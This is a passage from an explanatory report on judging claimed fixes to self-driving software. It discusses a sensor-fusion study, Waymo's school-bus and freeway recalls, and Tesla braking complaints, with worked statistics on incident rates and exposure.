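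Tao and colleagues tested the system closed-loop on 36 long CARLA routes, with a persistent fault on each. Its average driving scores were well above those of TransFuser, which combines the same two sensors without estimating their reliability:

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

This is stronger evidence than an open-loop path error. The routes were new to the system, and some faults were more severe than any in its training. But the faults were of the same 13 kinds it had trained on, so the driving scores don't measure how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind. Even among the familiar kinds, a shift in the camera's colours hardly changed the estimated uncertainty. When both sensors were damaged, the system gave the camera more weight as the damage grew, apparently because its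 uncertainty estimates rise more steeply for lidar than for the camera.

The comparison also lacks a run with both sensors clean. A system trained to discount faulty sensor data may sometimes discount good data too, for example by mistaking an unusual vehicle for a sensor fault. If performance fell by even a few points in clear weather, when most driving happens, the gain with a muddy lens might not be enough to lower total risk.

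## Judging a claimed fix from what happens on the road

Tests before release cover only the situations that a developer thought to include, so an evaluator also has to look at what the cars do afterwards. Waymo's recall over school buses is the best recent example. Waymo traced the failure to a change in its own software, and the incident that federal investigators have described in most detail happened on a clear, dry morning. Although bad weather did not cause the failure, an evaluator would have to reason the same way about a claimed fix for fog.

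American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, which is a small stop sign on its side. Traffic must wait until the bus driver retracts the arm.

### The software change and the recall

Waymo gave its account of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The new software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

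Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus. An incident in Atlanta that day may be the same one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car in Atlanta stopped, steered around the front of the bus near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal release schedule, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

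The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of no collisions, but it linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November.

Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses. This wording suggests that the cars had sometimes passed buses before August, for other reasons. If so, removing the new fault could only return the rate to its earlier level.

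### Incidents after the remedy

In a letter quoted by GovTech, Austin's school district soon objected that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". According to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, at least five of the district's recorded violations came after Waymo said it had issued an update. Some of those cars may not yet have received the hotfix, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, but that can't explain another violation the district reported on 1 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined.

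The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation in January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports, quoting the document, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

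Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) adds in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to keep discussing how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

The public counts don't settle whether the fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. But Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin district already knew of 20 by early January. The figure of 19 is therefore probably out of date, and it doesn't cover the rest of 2026.

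### What a majority can show

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of incidents before and after the remedy, and E₁ and E₂ the fleet's exposure in the two periods. The change in the rate is

rate ratio = (n₂/E₂) / (n₁/E₁)

If most incidents came after the remedy, n₂ is larger than n₁, which shows only that the rate ratio is larger than E₁/E₂. If exposure was five times as great in the later period, the incident rate could have fallen by almost 80 per cent and most incidents would still have come after the remedy.

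The two periods were very unequal. The hotfix ended 89 days after the release of the faulty software, and the query opened 354 days later. Allowing for holidays, schools were open for roughly 60 days in the earlier period and 170 in the later one. The fleet also grew. It was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo's published totals imply an average of about 4 million between the remedy and the end of June 2026. With more school days and more miles per week, the later period had nearly six times the exposure of the earlier one, though some of the added miles came from newer cars that the query does not cover.

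With that exposure, a bare majority would be consistent with the rate falling by more than 80 per cent. But "a majority" could also mean 95 per cent, in which case the rate would have more than tripled. If NHTSA's data ended in February 2026, the two periods were about equally long, and a majority would be a much worse sign for the remedy.

Reporting probably changed as well. NHTSA's investigation began with a single media report. Once the problem was public, the Austin district and Waymo both had reason to search their records, the district its buses' stop-arm camera recordings and Waymo its own logs. Incidents from early September were more likely to go unnoticed than those from December, so more of the known incidents would tend to fall in the later period even if nothing had changed on the road.

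NHTSA's statement shows that cars still passed stopped buses after the remedy, but not whether they did so less often, which is the second of the three claims a developer can make for a fix.

### No citations since March

If Waymo's reply is complete, it is good evidence that citations for the original fault fell sharply. Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault, all within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks from April to early November, so the old rate would have produced more than 30 citations. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for tests without a failure, 20 weeks without such a citation puts the rate below about 0.15 a week, a fall of at least about 90 per cent.

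However, not every incident leads to a citation, and the first case Waymo identified did not. The number of citations also depends on how keenly the police and school districts pursue violations, and a district already in dispute with Waymo might at some point have stopped writing $300 tickets.

Both statements can be true. Most of the later incidents may have happened between late November and March, before Waymo improved the software again. That would suggest that the present software is safer but that the November remedy did too little. Schools were open for only about 70 days in those months, so even if mileage had doubled, a majority of the incidents falling in that period would mean that the rate had dropped by little more than half at best. The recall query concerns the November remedy, and a later improvement would not show that this remedy had been adequate.

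### Counting encounters with buses

Miles are a crude measure of exposure here, because most miles do not take a car past a stopped school bus. A better denominator is the number of encounters, meaning the occasions on which a car met a bus that the law required it to stop for. In this hypothetical example, the same 60 illegal passes lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Before the update | After it, with few encounters | After it, with many encounters |
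|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 5,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Passes per 1,000 encounters | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Two thirds of the passes come after the update in both cases. To see whether chance could explain the difference in rates, an evaluator can work out what share of the passes would fall before the update if the rate had stayed the same:

expected share before = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂)

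With 8,000 later encounters, the expected share is 38 per cent, or about 23 of the 60 passes. The actual figure of 20 is close to that, so there is no sign that the update changed anything. With 40,000 later encounters, the expected share is 11 per cent, or about 7 passes. A figure of 20 would then be almost impossible by chance, so the update clearly helped.

### Whether the later incidents had the same cause

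NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the hotfix had reached every car. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, as did five human drivers.

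The January incident had a different immediate cause from the recalled fault. In the original fault, the car classified the bus as one it should wait for but gave more weight to getting out of its way. The hotfix reversed that priority. It could not help in January, because the car's software could not determine whether the signals were active and a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Both failures may reflect a deeper weakness, since in each a single wrong judgement was enough to make a stationary car move off beside an extended stop arm.

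One incident can't reveal the causes of the others, but distinguishing the original fault from other causes could change the verdict on the remedy. Suppose that, in the example with 40,000 later encounters, the original fault caused 16 of the 20 earlier passes and none of the 40 later ones. The hotfix would then have done what Waymo designed it to do. But the rate of illegal passes from all other causes would have risen from 0.8 to 1.0 per 1,000 encounters. With the larger fleet's additional encounters, those causes would have produced all 40 later passes.

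A fix can also move a failure elsewhere. If the updated cars waited longer at school buses and requested remote help more often, the remote agents would have had more chances to make a mistake. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Waymo could check by comparing how often its cars requested help at school buses before and after the hotfix.

### Two recalls over closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls are closer to the altered road scenes in the driving benchmarks. The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*:

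| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven times | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them all by 29 June |
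| 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed lanes, 11 times | Stopped freeway driving and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's measures after April dealt with closures like those in Phoenix, where signs at the ramp announced planned work. A month later the cars failed at a different kind of closure, where cones separated the cars from the next lane. Waymo attributed the June recall to software that sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards and sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

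Whether the November recall concerns the same failure depends on how broadly one defines the failure, but the result was at least partly the same. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame, in the Bay Area. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of such "recurring incursions" and that the recall came days later. All cars capable of driverless operation had received the June remedy by then, so the remedy did not stop cars from entering closed lanes.

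The November problem may still have a new cause. Waymo describes it only as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it. Hale (2026) notes in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the filing contains no final remedy. The recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June one covered only the fifth. The DMV also complained about a car that tried to get past a police vehicle slowing traffic, which is not a failure to recognise roadworks.

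An evaluator can tell little from the totals of 13 and 11 about whether the June update helped. Five of the spring entries happened on one day and seven on another, so several cars probably met the same closure, and the 13 entries may reflect only three independent failures. The cars' exposure to closures was also changing. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News, and suspended or restricted them several times in 2026. An evaluator would need to know how many closures the cars encountered, including those they handled properly.

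The timing of an assessment can also mislead. The incidents behind the November recall began on 1 October, three months after the June remedy had reached every car, so anyone who judged that remedy in September could easily have called it a success. The current ban on freeway driving will reduce the number of entries to zero, but it provides no evidence about the software, and neither does suspending service in bad weather.

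Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also covers another recall that Waymo announced the same day. Its cars sometimes stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand and then moved off too soon, as they had with school buses. The two faults may be unrelated, but an evaluator should ask whether the same part of the software controls when the car moves off in both situations.

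### Falling complaints about Tesla's braking

Complaints about unexpected braking in Tesla cars fell after the company released software updates for the problem in early 2022, and NHTSA closed its inquiry on 2 July 2026. The inquiry, opened in 2022, covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports 300 complaints when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed.

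Unexpected braking probably did become much rarer. Chance can't explain a fall in complaints of that size, and owners probably didn't just lose interest in complaining. If the 300 complaints had built up over about a year and the cars still braked unexpectedly as often in 2025, owners would have to have become about 16 times less likely to report it. The number of cars under investigation was also fixed, so a growing fleet did not distort the comparison as it did with Waymo.

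The complaints are weaker evidence that the updates of early 2022 caused the decline. Complaints more than halved between 2024 and 2025 and kept falling, years after the updates, whereas a single successful update should produce a sharp drop and then a steady low level. Later software may have helped, or drivers may have used the assistance features less or grown used to the braking. Regulators also tend to open an inquiry when complaints are unusually frequent, so some decline would have followed anyway.

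NHTSA's second reason for closing the inquiry was that the braking posed little demonstrated danger. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. The closure is therefore not a finding that Tesla had eliminated the fault.

The complaints also can't show whether the cars became safer overall. The simplest way to prevent unnecessary braking is to make a car brake less readily, but it may then brake too late for a real obstacle. Drivers complain when a car brakes for nothing, but if they see an obstacle and brake for it themselves, they may never notice that the car failed to react. To judge overall safety, Tesla would also have to count late and missed braking.

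### Records to request

NHTSA can demand internal records, and in December 2025 it sent Waymo NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to find out how widespread the school bus problem was. An evaluator who wants to judge a remedy should ask for at least five kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could settle about the school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What the car detected in each incident, why it moved, and any advice from a remote agent | Whether the original fault persisted |
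| Affected versions | The software on the car at the time, and the date on which each car got the update | Whether the violations in mid-November involved cars without the hotfix |
| Encounters | Every stopped bus that the cars met, including those they waited for | Whether the rate fell |
| Place and condition | Failures and encounters by city, road layout, light and weather | Whether a fix that works on a bright afternoon also works on a dark winter morning |
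| New failures | Anything that became more frequent after the release, such as needless stops or being hit from behind | Whether total risk fell |

The operator's own logs have a blind spot. If a car never recognises a school bus, the software may record neither an encounter nor a failure. Cameras on the buses provide an independent list, and comparing the two lists gives an estimate of how many incidents both missed:

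estimated total = (incidents in the logs × incidents on the bus cameras) / incidents on both

If one city's logs contain 30 illegal passes, its bus cameras recorded 20, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. The two lists together contain only 35 different incidents, so both missed about five. The method assumes the logs and the cameras miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, for instance in the dark, the true total is higher than the estimate.

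The dates on which each car received an update also make it possible to compare updated cars with those still waiting. While Waymo was installing the hotfix, some cars had the old software and others the new, on the same streets and in the same weeks, so comparing them would remove the effects of holidays, fleet growth and publicity. The 12-day installation was too short to compare citations, because at the earlier rate the whole fleet would have received only about three in that time. Encounters in which a car began to move and then stopped again would be more common, and Waymo could compare those without leaving a known fault on the road longer than necessary.
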